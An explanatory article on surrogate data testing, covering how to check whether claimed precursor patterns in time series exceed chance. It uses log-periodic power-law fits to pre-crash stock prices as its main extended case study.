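# Testing Claimed Warning Patterns Against Synthetic Data

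## What it takes to show that a warning pattern is real

Surrogate data testing is a statistical method for checking whether a pattern in a series of measurements is more than chance would produce. An analyst describes how the data would look without the pattern, generates many artificial series that fit the description, and runs the same analysis on the artificial series and the real one. If the artificial series show the pattern about as strongly, its presence in the real one is no evidence of anything special. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues set out the method in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (1992) for physicists looking for chaos in fluids, brain waves and sunspots. The same reasoning applies to precursors, which are patterns that supposedly appear before an event and help predict it. Researchers have reported precursors of stock market crashes, large earthquakes, epileptic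 seizures and abrupt changes in climate.

One such report concerns October 1987, when the main US stock indexes lost 30 percent or more in four trading days. In *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas*, Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud fitted three curves to the S&P 500 index over roughly the two years before the crash. The first, constant growth of about 30 percent a year, did not capture an apparent acceleration that began more than a year before the crash. The second was a power law, here a curve that steepens toward a date (the critical time) at which its slope becomes infinite. It fitted only slightly better, since the variance of the index around the constant-growth curve was about 1.1 times the variance around the power law. The third curve, which physicists call a log-periodic power law, added oscillations that grow shorter as the critical time nears. This cut the variance by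 a factor of more than three, and the fitted critical time was within a few days of the crash.

Log-periodic curves are still in use. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which assesses whether AI is in a financial bubble, includes one among its diagnostics. It lists backtest overfitting (tuning a method until it matches the past) among the weaknesses of a newer variant.

A threefold drop in variance is a good fit. What would show that it is also a warning?

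### Three claims that need separate evidence

Curve fitting can show that the pattern is in the data: the S&P 500 followed an accelerating, oscillating path before October 1987. It is a stronger claim that ordinary market fluctuation would rarely produce such a path. A forecaster also needs evidence that a crash is more likely after the pattern appears. It is easy to go straight from a good fit to a forecast without establishing either of these further claims.

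*Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, a paper by proponents of the log-periodic curve, reports fitting the curve to fifty 400-week stretches drawn at random from the Dow Jones average between 1910 and 1996. Eleven of the fits were about as close as those before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. The paper calls this outcome encouraging because only six of the eleven also had parameters in the same range as the fits before those crashes. Even so, a forecaster who relied on closeness of fit would have seen the pattern in about a fifth of the randomly chosen periods.

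A later defence, *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, reports a test that rejects, at the 99.8 percent level, the hypothesis that a standard statistical model of prices generated oscillations as strong as those before the 1929 and 1987 crashes. The paper notes that the test makes "no reference to a crash", so the result concerns whether ordinary fluctuation can explain the oscillations and leaves open whether they predict crashes. Quiet periods matter as much as crashes for testing that prediction. Sornette and colleagues write that they also scanned periods without crashes for significant oscillations and found none, but they don't say how many periods they scanned or how many fits they ran.

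### Why a close fit settles little

The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of a series' variation that a fitted curve accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1 and tends to be high in data that drift, even when they contain no real pattern. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. These series have no trend, yet a straight line fitted to one yields an R-squared of around 0.44, and a longer sample does not lower it. This happens because a random walk usually ends some distance from where it began, and a sloping line accounts for much of that change. Nelson and Kang also found that standard tests for a trend are strongly biased toward reporting one. The tests treat neighbouring points as separate pieces of evidence, although each value is mostly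 carried over from the one before.

More flexible curves fit better still. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) fitted the log-periodic curve to simulated measurements from communication networks. R-squared was 0.999 on series with built-in log-periodic oscillations, which is between its values on two kinds of series without them, 1.000 on a smooth power law and 0.996 on an S-shaped rise.

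An R-squared of 0.99 is informative only when compared with the values that the same fit reaches on similar series without the pattern. A surrogate test provides those values.

### The steps of the test

The analyst starts by stating a null model, a full description of how the data would arise if the claimed pattern were not there. For a stock index, a reasonable null model has random daily changes that alternate between calm and turbulent spells, as they do in real markets. A null model that is too simple makes almost any series look remarkable. In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz cubed every value of ordinary correlated noise, as a distorting instrument might, and produced a series with violent bursts that could pass for groups of neurons firing together. Surrogates, synthetic series with the same spread of values and the same correlation over time, had bursts of the same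 kind. An analyst who compared the original series with independent random numbers would have found a difference, and might have taken it for a discovery about neurons.

The analyst next has to choose a test statistic without consulting the data under test. This statistic is a single number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. For 1987, it could be the factor by which the oscillating curve reduces the variance. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that optimising the statistic on the real series, even informally, rules out a fair comparison with the surrogates.

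The analyst then generates surrogate series under the null model, using methods that preserve different properties of the real data, and runs the same analysis on each one, including the smoothing, the choice of window and the search for the best parameters. Sornette and colleagues, for example, searched a grid of critical times and oscillation frequencies before choosing their best fit. Every surrogate needs the same search, because trying more curves also improves the best fit to noise.

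Judging a pattern by eye is a poor substitute for testing it against synthetic data. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) recount a story about GAME, a computer program that hid a particle physicist's real histogram among a hundred others simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it thought that two of the histograms showed a real effect, but both were simulated, and he had dismissed his own data as noise.

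Last, the analyst ranks the real result among the surrogate results. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. If k of N surrogates do at least as well as the real series, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

The 1s added to k and N come from counting the real series itself. If the null model is right, the real series is one more draw from it, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 series. Its chance of landing in the top k + 1 places is therefore (k + 1)/(N + 1).

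A real series that beats every surrogate has k = 0, so its p-value is 1/(N + 1). A one-sided test therefore needs at least 19 surrogates to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, because 19 give a p-value of exactly 1/20, while 18 give 1/19, or about 0.053. A two-sided test, which counts extreme results in either direction, needs at least 39. A one-sided test with a threshold of 0.01 needs at least 99.

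Using the plain fraction k/N as the p-value gives too many false positives, that is, patterns declared real in data that do not contain them. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 surrogates, k/N is at or below 0.05 when k is 0 or 1, which happens under the null model in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5 percent of the time. The fraction can also equal zero, which makes no sense for a finite set of surrogates. In their genetics example, 30,000 genes are each tested with 1,000 random reshufflings. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene differed between the groups under comparison, and no later correction could remove them.

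### Searching in many places

A single test at the 0.05 level has a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If an analyst tests 20 independent windows of a series that contains no pattern, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 64 percent. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and it arises whenever someone searches many windows, regions or parameters and reports the best result.

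In practice windows overlap, so their results are correlated and the true figure is lower than 64 percent, though it can still be far above 5 percent. Grosso and colleagues cite a simulation of a regression that changes at an unknown point. In it, an analyst who tries every possible point and applies an ordinary 5 percent test to the best one gets a false positive 20.8 percent of the time.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 20 gives 0.0025 for each window, and by the rank formula a p-value that low requires at least 399 surrogates. This correction is also stricter than necessary when windows overlap. Repeating the search on every surrogate is usually better. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, describe this as the straightforward approach in their field, where it means simulating many experiments that contain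 only background and finding the largest signal-like fluctuation in each. For a stock index, the analyst would fit all 20 windows of each surrogate, keep the best fit, and rank the best real fit among those. The surrogate windows overlap just as the real ones do, so the comparison accounts for the overlap without a formula, and 19 surrogates are again enough for 0.05.

A surrogate test only works for a search that somebody wrote down. An analyst may have tried other indexes, starting dates or test statistics and dropped them when they showed nothing. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar present the American Statistical Association's position that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran, and that p-values are "essentially uninterpretable" without this disclosure. Surrogates alone also don't correct for choosing a series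 because an event followed it.

Sometimes the search spans a whole field. Grosso and colleagues describe a 1968 survey in which the physicist Rosenfeld estimated that particle physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year in their histograms. At that rate, chance alone would produce several bumps a year that each had a probability of only about 1 in 32,000. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for results close to today's standard threshold for a discovery, a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million.

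### What a rejection establishes

When the real series outranks nearly all the surrogates, the analyst rejects the null model. As Theiler and Prichard explain in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, rejection means that a test statistic like the observed one would be unlikely if the null model were true. It does not prove the null model false, or even improbable. The fault may also lie in a part of the null model that is unrelated to the claimed pattern. For example, if a model of stock prices leaves out bursts of volatility, a test can reject it because of those bursts, even when the data contain no log-periodic oscillation.

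A failure to reject is even less informative. The null model may be right, or the test may have too little power, which is the chance of detecting a real pattern. Power depends on how strong the pattern is. Jeevanige and colleagues measured it for a test that combined four criteria, one of which required at least three full oscillations. They varied the size of the oscillations relative to the underlying acceleration. At a relative size of 2 percent, the test detected the oscillations in 85 percent of runs, and from 5 percent upward it detected them in every run.

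Power is of little use without a low false positive rate. When Jeevanige and colleagues used only the count of oscillations, they wrongly detected the pattern in 85 percent of pure power-law series and 60 percent of pure noise series. When they used all four criteria, they got no false positives on any of five kinds of control series. But they ran only 40 series of each kind, which is too few to rule out a false positive rate of several percent for any one kind.

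Schreiber and Schmitz show how ambiguous a negative result can be. They compared 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate record that begins in 1866, with 99 surrogates to look for nonlinear structure. The real record was no more predictable than the surrogates. They still thought the climate process was most likely nonlinear, and that a single monthly record captured too little of the process for the test to detect this.

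Even after a sound rejection, a forecaster who sees the pattern needs to know how rare the event is to judge how much to worry. Grosso and colleagues note this for the classifiers that sort particle collisions. Suppose a pattern appears before 90 percent of crashes and in 5 percent of quiet periods, and that one period in 100 leads to a crash. Among 10,000 periods, the pattern appears in 90 of the 100 that precede a crash and in 495 of the 9,900 quiet ones. The probability of a crash when the pattern appears is therefore 90 in 585, or about 15 percent. That is about fifteen times the overall rate, but about 85 percent of the alarms are false.

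## How synthetic comparison series are made

Surrogate series are made either by scrambling the real data while holding some of their properties fixed, or by fitting a model to the data and simulating new series from it. The choice of method determines what a test can detect, because the test will miss a claimed pattern that the surrogates still contain.

### Shuffling values and blocks

The simplest recipe puts the values in random order. Take six numbers that rise faster and faster, as a supposed precursor might:

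1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 11

Shuffling the series might give 5, 11, 2, 8, 1, 3. The values are the same, so the mean, variance and extremes don't change. Shuffling removes everything that depends on order, including the trend and the autocorrelation (the similarity between each value and the ones shortly before it). The null model here is a series of independent draws from one distribution.

Rejecting that model is rarely informative, because in most series where people look for precursors, each value depends partly on earlier ones. Today's temperature resembles yesterday's whether or not the climate is about to change. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that shuffling such a series to test its correlation with another gives p-values that are too small.

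Shuffling suits the daily changes in a share price better, since they have little correlation from one day to the next. Adding up the shuffled changes gives an artificial price path that starts and ends where the real one did but takes a different route. The path contains only daily changes that really occurred, so shuffling cannot show how likely a larger extreme would be, as Moore and Altmann (2026) note in *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions*.

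Block resampling preserves some of the dependence between nearby values. The analyst cuts the series into consecutive blocks and rearranges them, or draws blocks at random with repeats allowed. With blocks of two, the six numbers might become 8, 11, 1, 2, 3, 5. This keeps the dependence within each block, even when it is too irregular for a simple formula, but removes dependence across the joins. The method can therefore test for structure that lasts longer than a block. Blocks need to be longer than the period over which ordinary fluctuations depend on one another, and much shorter than the claimed pattern. Rearranging blocks also adds artificial jumps to a trending series. In the example, the drop from 11 to 1 is larger than any change in the original.

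### Randomising the phases

Any series of N equally spaced values is the sum of its mean and a set of waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles over the record. Each wave has a size and a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. The Fourier transform finds both. For the wave with k cycles, it is

X(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, 1, ..., N − 1

The squared size |X(k)|² is the power at that frequency, and the list of all the powers is the power spectrum. To make a surrogate, the analyst multiplies each X(k) by e^(iφ(k)), where φ(k) is a random angle, and transforms back. This factor has length 1, so

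|X(k) e^(iφ(k))|² = |X(k)|²

and the spectrum stays the same. To get real numbers back, the analyst sets φ(N − k) = −φ(k) and leaves the mean alone. When N is even, the fastest wave, which alternates at every step, can only stay as it is or change sign.

The six numbers have a mean of 5 and split into three waves. Changing the phase of a wave slides it along the record, and whatever runs off the end re-enters at the start. In the table, the one-cycle wave slides by two steps, the two-cycle wave slides by one, and the fastest wave stays put. (Real random phases slide waves by fractions of a step as well.)

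| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | −1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 52 |
| Two cycles | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Three cycles | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Original (waves + 5)** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** | **8** | **11** | **74 around the mean** |
| One cycle, moved | 4 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 52 |
| Two cycles, moved | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 16 |
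| Three cycles, unmoved | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Surrogate (waves + 5)** | **10** | **7** | **3** | **4** | **−1** | **7** | **74 around the mean** |

The last column shows how much each wave contributes to the variance, and it is the same before and after. The shuffled series 5, 11, 2, 8, 1, 3 also has a total of 74, but its three waves contribute about 22, 19 and 33. Shuffling has moved much of the variance from slow movements to fast ones.

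A burst, a sudden turn or an acceleration toward a particular date occurs only where many waves line up, and phase randomisation destroys that alignment. The null model is a stationary linear process with Gaussian noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and random shocks drawn from a bell curve, under rules that never change. A phase-randomised surrogate cannot be used to test a claim that the data contain a steady cycle, because it contains the same cycle at the same strength. Testing that claim requires a null model with no cycle.

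### Keeping the original values as well

The surrogate in the table includes −1, which would be impossible if the data were counts. Adding many waves with random phases also pushes the values toward a bell curve, so data with a few very large values lose them. The amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT) of Theiler and colleagues deals with this in three steps:

1. Draw N random numbers from a bell curve and arrange them in the same rank order as the data, with the smallest where the data are smallest, and so on.
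2. Randomise the phases of this new series.
3. Arrange the original data values in the rank order of the result.

The surrogate has exactly the same values as the data and roughly the same spectrum. Its null model is linear noise measured by an instrument that may stretch or squeeze the scale but never gives a larger value a lower reading.

These surrogates match the original spectrum only roughly, which can be a problem. Schreiber and Schmitz made 19 of them from 4,096 breathing measurements from a patient with sleep apnoea. The surrogates had too little power at the main breathing frequency and too much at slower and faster ones. The iterative version of the algorithm corrects this by alternating between two steps. The first gives the surrogate the right power at each frequency while keeping its current phases. The second replaces each value with the original value of the same rank. This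 disturbs the spectrum slightly, so the analyst repeats both steps until the order stops changing. Stopping after the second step gives exact values and an approximate spectrum, and stopping after the first does the reverse.

Researchers often use several kinds of surrogate together. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) compares the waiting times between bursts, which are brief radio flashes from space, with 1,000 shuffled series and 1,000 iterative ones. The shuffled series test whether the waiting times have any memory, and the iterative ones test whether that memory goes beyond ordinary autocorrelation.

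### Simulating from a fitted model

A model with a few parameters is often easier to defend than a scrambled record, because it describes how the data could have arisen. Three models are common in tests of precursors.

The first is the random walk:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + c + e(t)

Here c is the average step and e(t) is random noise. The analyst estimates c and the spread of the steps from the data. This is a natural first null model for a claimed trend or acceleration in a price.

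Red noise, or a first-order autoregressive process (AR(1)), adds a pull back toward a mean:

x(t) = a₀ + a₁ x(t − 1) + σ e(t)

Theiler and colleagues fit the red-noise model xₜ = a₀ + a₁xₜ₋₁ + σeₜ, where eₜ is random noise with unit variance, using the data's mean μ, variance v and correlation between neighbouring values, a₁. The other parameters are then a₀ = μ(1 − a₁) and σ² = v(1 − a₁²). Values k steps apart have a correlation of a₁ᵏ, so with a₁ = 0.9 the correlation is still 0.35 after ten steps. Red noise can therefore produce slow swings without any underlying cycle, which makes it a suitable null model for testing claimed oscillations.

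Red noise is also the starting point for tests of critical slowing down, the slower recovery from disturbances that theory predicts near some tipping points. In *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues relate a₁ to the rate of recovery, α, by a₁ = e^(−αΔ), where Δ is the time between measurements. As recovery slows, α falls toward 0 and a₁ rises toward 1. Simulating series with a constant a₁ shows how much the estimated value drifts upward by chance. Du Plessis and colleagues note that this model cannot represent a system that oscillates as it loses stability. A model that uses at least two earlier values is better for such systems.

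The third model, GARCH, describes volatility that clusters in time. In its usual form, a day's return r(t) is a random number z(t) multiplied by a changing volatility s(t):

r(t) = s(t) z(t), with s(t)² = ω + α r(t − 1)² + β s(t − 1)²

(The α here is unrelated to the recovery rate.) Suppose ω = 0.05, α = 0.1 and β = 0.85, which makes the long-run variance 1. After an ordinary day, a fall of four times the normal size raises the next day's variance to 0.05 + 1.6 + 0.85 = 2.5. On average the excess then shrinks by 5 percent a day, so about half of it remains two weeks later. The direction of the next move stays unpredictable. Phase randomisation would lose these turbulent spells, because uncorrelated returns have a nearly flat spectrum, and surrogates with a flat spectrum have no such spells. GARCH is therefore usually the fairer comparison for a claimed pattern in stock prices.

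Earthquake researchers simulate catalogues from the ETAS model, in which earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. Researchers who study seizure prediction randomise the times of the seizures.

### Cutting windows from the real record

When the record is long, an analyst can compare the stretch before an event with stretches of equal length from random dates. These random windows keep all the features of real data, including those nobody has modelled, except the connection with the event. The comparison can test whether a pattern is more common before crashes than at other times, but it cannot rule out ordinary fluctuation as an explanation, because the mechanism behind the pattern may also operate in quiet periods.

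The number of independent windows is often small. For example, the Dow Jones record used in the log-periodic test on fifty random stretches contains only about eleven non-overlapping 400-week windows. If one of them precedes the crash under study, the lowest possible p-value from comparing it with the other ten is 1/11, or about 0.09. Drawing thousands of overlapping windows does little to lower this limit. The analyst must also decide beforehand how to treat windows that end just before other crashes, since including them makes a real precursor look common.

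### Typical and constrained realisations

A series simulated from red noise with a₁ = 0.9 will rarely have a measured correlation of exactly 0.9. Theiler and Prichard call such series typical realisations, because they are ordinary outputs of the fitted model. Constrained realisations match chosen properties of the data exactly. For example, shuffled series have the same values as the data, and phase-randomised series have the same spectrum.

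A null model usually covers a whole family of processes, such as red noise with any value of a₁, and the analyst can only estimate which one is right. An error in this estimate doesn't affect the test if the test statistic has the same distribution for every process in the family. Statisticians call such a statistic pivotal. With any other statistic, the analyst may be comparing the data with the wrong distribution.

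Theiler and Prichard show this with the null hypothesis that the data are independent draws from a bell curve with unknown mean and variance. Their first statistic was the average fourth power of the values, which depends heavily on both unknowns. They simulated surrogates from the fitted bell curve and set the test to reject a true null hypothesis 5 percent of the time, but it almost never did. It also had little power against data spread evenly over an interval. Both problems arose because the surrogates varied in mean and variance around the values measured in the data, which widened the range of surrogate results and left the result for the original data near the middle.

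Either of two changes repaired the test. Subtracting the mean from the values and dividing by the squared variance made the statistic pivotal, which raised the false positive rate to the intended 5 percent. Rescaling every surrogate to the exact mean and variance of the data worked about as well and did not require a new statistic.

*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) takes the first route. It tests whether a warning signal changes slope at an unknown point, using a statistic that is unaffected by the original slope, starting level or noise size. The statistic's null distribution depends only on the number of measurements, so simulations of one line with noise are valid for all lines. The quality of a log-periodic fit is not guaranteed to have this property, and may well depend on how persistent and volatile the fitted price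 model is.

Constrained surrogates are not always more powerful than typical ones. Moore and Altmann compared the two on simulated samples from five families of distributions, using the largest value as the statistic and a threshold of 10 percent. In short samples, tests with typical surrogates rejected true null models less than 10 percent of the time, while tests with constrained surrogates rejected them at the 10 percent rate. For common statistics, constrained surrogates tended to be better at detecting values that were too low, and typical surrogates at detecting those that were too high.

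Moore and Altmann's study of the 2019–20 Australian bushfires shows the benefit of being free to choose the test statistic. Earlier work had linked the season's severity to a critical transition, partly because fire sizes seemed to follow a power law. A standard test of overall fit gave little reason to reject a lognormal distribution, a family that includes power laws as a limiting case. Moore and Altmann then tested the size of the largest fire against constrained surrogates. As the sample size approached that of the full dataset, rejection of the lognormal became practically certain, because the model predicted larger fires than any that occurred.

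Only some properties can be constrained exactly. For others, Schreiber and Schmitz shuffle the series, then swap pairs of values until it matches a chosen list of features. They did this for 1,500 daily returns on a German financial future, matching the correlations up to five days apart and the running mean and variance in 100-day windows. These surrogates have volatile periods on the same dates as the data, whereas in GARCH simulations such periods occur at random times. The real series was no more asymmetric in time than the 19 surrogates it was compared with. Adding constraints can leave the test with little power, because the surrogates come to resemble the data too closely.

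### Failures of Fourier surrogates

The Fourier transform treats a record as a loop in which the last value comes just before the first. We can see the effect in the six numbers if we measure each value from the mean, multiply each pair of neighbours and add up the products. If the last and first values count as neighbours, the sum is 12 for both the original series and its phase-randomised surrogate. Without that pair, it is 36 for the original and 2 for the surrogate. The surrogate has kept the memory of the loop but lost most of the memory in the actual series, because the loop includes the drop from 11 back to 1.

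In a longer series, the plunge appears as roughness throughout the surrogate. Schreiber and Schmitz demonstrate this with 1,500 values of strongly correlated linear noise. The mismatch between the first and last values contributed only 0.45 percent of the total power, but it dominated the high frequencies. A test could reject the null model simply because the surrogates were rougher than the data. Cutting the series to 1,350 values, with the first and last nearly equal, removed the problem.

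Another remedy is windowing, which multiplies the data by a curve that falls to zero at both ends. In *Surrogate data pathologies and the false-positive rejection of the null hypothesis*, Rapp, Cellucci and colleagues (2001) applied a surrogate test to linearly filtered random numbers. The test wrongly detected nonlinear structure. They traced this error to numerical errors in the Fourier transform, and windowing eliminated it, but this is only a single example. Theiler and colleagues found that windowing suppressed spurious fast waves but added a spurious slow one. Schreiber and Schmitz object that after windowing, the original data can't be recovered exactly from the transformed data.

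Neither remedy suits a precursor very well, because an accelerating series ends far from where it began. Matching the ends would discard the run-up to the event, and windowing would flatten it. Luo, Nakamura and Small's *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* describes a method that avoids the Fourier transform by adding the series to a delayed copy of itself. If the process is linear, the sum follows the same rules as the original. But this method also assumes that those rules don't change over time.

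The amplitude-adjusted algorithms can err in both directions. Kugiumtzis, in *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*, raised simulated red noise to various powers and tested it for nonlinear dynamics, which it did not have. The original algorithm gave far too many false positives for even powers, which reverse the order of some values. The iterative version, stopped after the reordering step, gave too many in almost every case, because its surrogates varied so little that a small error in their autocorrelation could cause a rejection. Kugiumtzis recommends first comparing the data and surrogates on a linear statistic. If they differ on it, the surrogates do not represent the null model, and a nonlinear test will be misleading.

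Räth, Gliozzi and colleagues found the opposite error in *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011). They made 200 surrogates by each method from the X-ray brightness of an active galaxy and from daily returns of the Dow Jones index since 1896. If the surrogates' phases had been unrelated, as they should be, typically fewer than one in 200 would have exceeded the researchers' limit for phase correlation. Up to 110 of the amplitude-adjusted surrogates and up to 138 of the iterative ones did. The surrogates therefore contained some of the structure under test, and tests using either algorithm detected no nonlinearity in either series. When the researchers converted the data to a bell curve before using plain phase randomisation, the galaxy series differed from its surrogates by about eight standard deviations and the Dow Jones series by about six.

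This remedy is open to Kugiumtzis's earlier objection to similar methods, that a result for converted data may not hold for the original values. Even so, failure to reject the null hypothesis with either amplitude-adjusted algorithm is weak evidence that a series is linear.

### Series with a trend

All the standard Fourier surrogates are stationary, meaning their statistical properties do not change over time. Simulations in *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* show that tests using these surrogates readily reject linear processes whose properties change. This is a serious limitation when testing for precursors, which are by definition changes over time. If the data have a rising trend and the surrogates do not, a rejection may reflect only the trend, even when the claim concerns oscillations or variability around it.

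One solution is to keep the trend in the surrogates. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes small-shuffle surrogates, in which values move only short distances. The six numbers might become 2, 1, 3, 8, 5, 11, which still rise overall. This tests for short-range structure around the trend, but not for a slow oscillation, which the shuffle would also preserve.

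More commonly, analysts subtract a smooth curve and study what remains. The subtraction can create a warning signal. For example, suppose a series with no noise doubles at each step: 12, 24, 48, 96, 192. Subtracting the average of the latest three values leaves 20, 40 and 80. These remainders also double, so their standard deviation in a sliding window doubles with each step. An analyst looking for rising variance will find it, although nothing has fluctuated. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025), a study of epidemic warnings that uses this kind of backward-looking average, cautions that insufficient detrending can produce spurious patterns and that results may vary with the width of the averaging window.

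A curve that follows the data too closely causes the reverse problem. Critical slowing down appears as slower swings around the trend. A flexible curve follows those swings too, so removing the trend also removes them.

Making surrogates from the detrended data does not solve this. If subtracting the trend has created a rise in variance, stationary surrogates of the remainders will not have that rise, and the artefact will look significant. The safer procedure is to generate fluctuations under the null model, add them to the estimated trend, and detrend every surrogate exactly as the real data were detrended. The artefact then appears in both the real and the surrogate data. The analyst should repeat this with several smoothing widths, because the estimated trend is also uncertain. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024),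 a review of such methods, similarly advises including properties of the detection method in the null hypothesis.

Earlier processing of the data can also make a surrogate method unsuitable. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (2023) rules out Fourier surrogates for an ocean salinity record because the way the record was compiled had altered the autocorrelation in its earlier part. Surrogates made from the full record would have spread that alteration over all dates.

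To check whether detrending has removed a real signal, an analyst can add a positive control, which consists of synthetic series that contain the pattern. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses series whose recovery rate declines toward the end, and pairs each with two in which the rate stays constant. All of these series go through the same detrending, sliding windows and trend test as the road measurements. If the procedure misses the decline in series built to contain it, its failure to find one in real data is little evidence that none exists.

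## Log-periodic oscillations before stock market crashes

The log-periodic pattern that Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud saw before the crash of October 1987 comes with an exact formula and a theory of how traders behave. Its proponents have also tested it on synthetic prices, and their long dispute with critics shows how much the results of such tests depend on the testers' choices.

### The formula

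The usual form of the log-periodic power law (LPPL) appears in a reply to critics by Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*:

ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

Here p(t) is the expected price at time t, before the critical time tc. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* reports the values in the table, which come from a fit to the S&P 500 before October 1987. That fit used the price instead of its logarithm, so A, B and C are in index points.

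| Parameter | Meaning | 1987 fit |
|---|---|---|
| tc | Critical time, when the slope becomes infinite | 1987.74 (late September) |
| A | Level that the curve reaches at the critical time | 411 |
| B | Size of the acceleration, negative for a rising price | −165 |
| m | Exponent; between 0 and 1, the curve steepens but the price stays finite | 0.33 |
| C | Size of the oscillations | 12.2 |
| ω | Frequency of the oscillations in the logarithm of the remaining time | 7.4 |

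The seventh parameter, φ, shifts the peaks. The cosine completes a cycle each time ln(tc − t) falls by 2π/ω, which means that the remaining time shrinks by a constant factor:

λ = e^(2π/ω)

With ω = 7.4, λ is about 2.3. If one peak comes 24 months before the critical time, the next three come about 10, 4.4 and 1.9 months before it.

For any choice of tc, m, ω and φ, ordinary regression gives the best A, B and C, so the computer searches over only four parameters. Even so, quite different combinations can fit almost equally well. For windows of about eight years, the proponents use a longer formula with two more parameters, so that, far from the critical time, the acceleration can flatten and the frequency can change.

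### Traders who imitate one another

The theory behind the formula comes from Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette's *Crashes as Critical Points* (2000). In their model, each trader i is either a buyer (s = +1) or a seller (s = −1), and chooses by the rule

s(i) = sign(K Σ s(j) + σ e(i))

The sum runs over the traders whom i listens to, K is the strength of imitation, e(i) is a random private signal and σ is the weight of that signal. When K is small, opinions differ and orders to buy and sell roughly cancel. As K approaches a critical value, large groups of traders come to agree, and a small disturbance can tip the whole market. Johansen and colleagues assume that K rises smoothly and reaches its critical value at tc. They also assume that the hazard rate h(t), the probability per unit of time that a crash happens now if it has not happened yet, grows in the same way as the market's sensitivity:

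h(t) ≈ B′(tc − t)^(m−1)

The next step links this risk to the price. Suppose that a crash would cut the price by a fraction κ. Rational investors will hold the share only if its growth makes up for the danger, so while no crash occurs the price must grow at the rate κh(t). Adding up this growth over time gives

ln p(t) = A − (κB′/m)(tc − t)^m

This is the formula without its oscillations. In this theory the price accelerates because a crash is becoming more likely.

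The oscillations depend on which traders influence each other. If the traders form a regular grid, the model gives the plain power law. Johansen and colleagues also consider a network built by repeatedly replacing every link between two traders with a diamond of four links. This network looks the same only when magnified by particular factors, λ, λ², λ³ and so on, a property called discrete scale invariance. The exponent can then be a complex number, m + iω, and the real part of (tc − t)^(m+iω) is (tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t)), which is the oscillating term.

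Brée and Joseph, in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010), object that the proponents do not justify the smooth rise in K or its link to the hazard rate. They also point out that a hazard rate cannot be negative, so the fitted curve should never fall, but in 18 of 30 published fits it fell at times. In their 2011 reply, Sornette and colleagues call this point "well taken and convincing" and suggest that some bubbles obey the pricing condition and others do not. This theory therefore does not explain those 18 cases, though the curve may still describe them.

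### Synthetic prices and random windows

The proponents' main surrogate test uses GARCH, the model with clustered volatility. *Crashes as Critical Points* explains the test's best-known result, the rejection at the 99.8 percent level. Johansen and colleagues generated 1,000 series of 400 weeks each and fitted the longer formula to each one. A fit qualified if its exponent was between 0.45 and 0.85, its frequency between 4 and 14, and its transition time (one of the two extra parameters) between 3 and 16 years. Sixty-six series qualified. The researchers then set aside 64 of these for not looking much like the index before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, mainly because they had only one or two oscillations, which left two in 1,000, or 0.2 percent.

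By the rank formula, 66 qualifying surrogates give a p-value of 67/1,001, or 0.067, and two give 3/1,001, or 0.003. Whether the result passes the conventional 0.05 threshold therefore depends on visual inspection. Requiring several oscillations is reasonable, but the requirement should have been part of the test statistic from the start. The original paper describes the result more cautiously than the later defence does, as roughly equivalent to "the usual 95 % confidence interval" for a single event.

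The acceptance ranges are another weakness. The fits to 1929 and 1987 had exponents of 0.63 and 0.68, frequencies of 5.0 and 8.9, and transition times of 14 and 11 years. Johansen and colleagues chose ranges around these values, so the two real series were certain to qualify, while each surrogate had to fall within them by chance. If the real fits had been different, the ranges would have been too, and other surrogates would have qualified. This biases the p-value downward. The bias may be modest, since the ranges are wide, but nobody can calculate it without a rule for setting the ranges.

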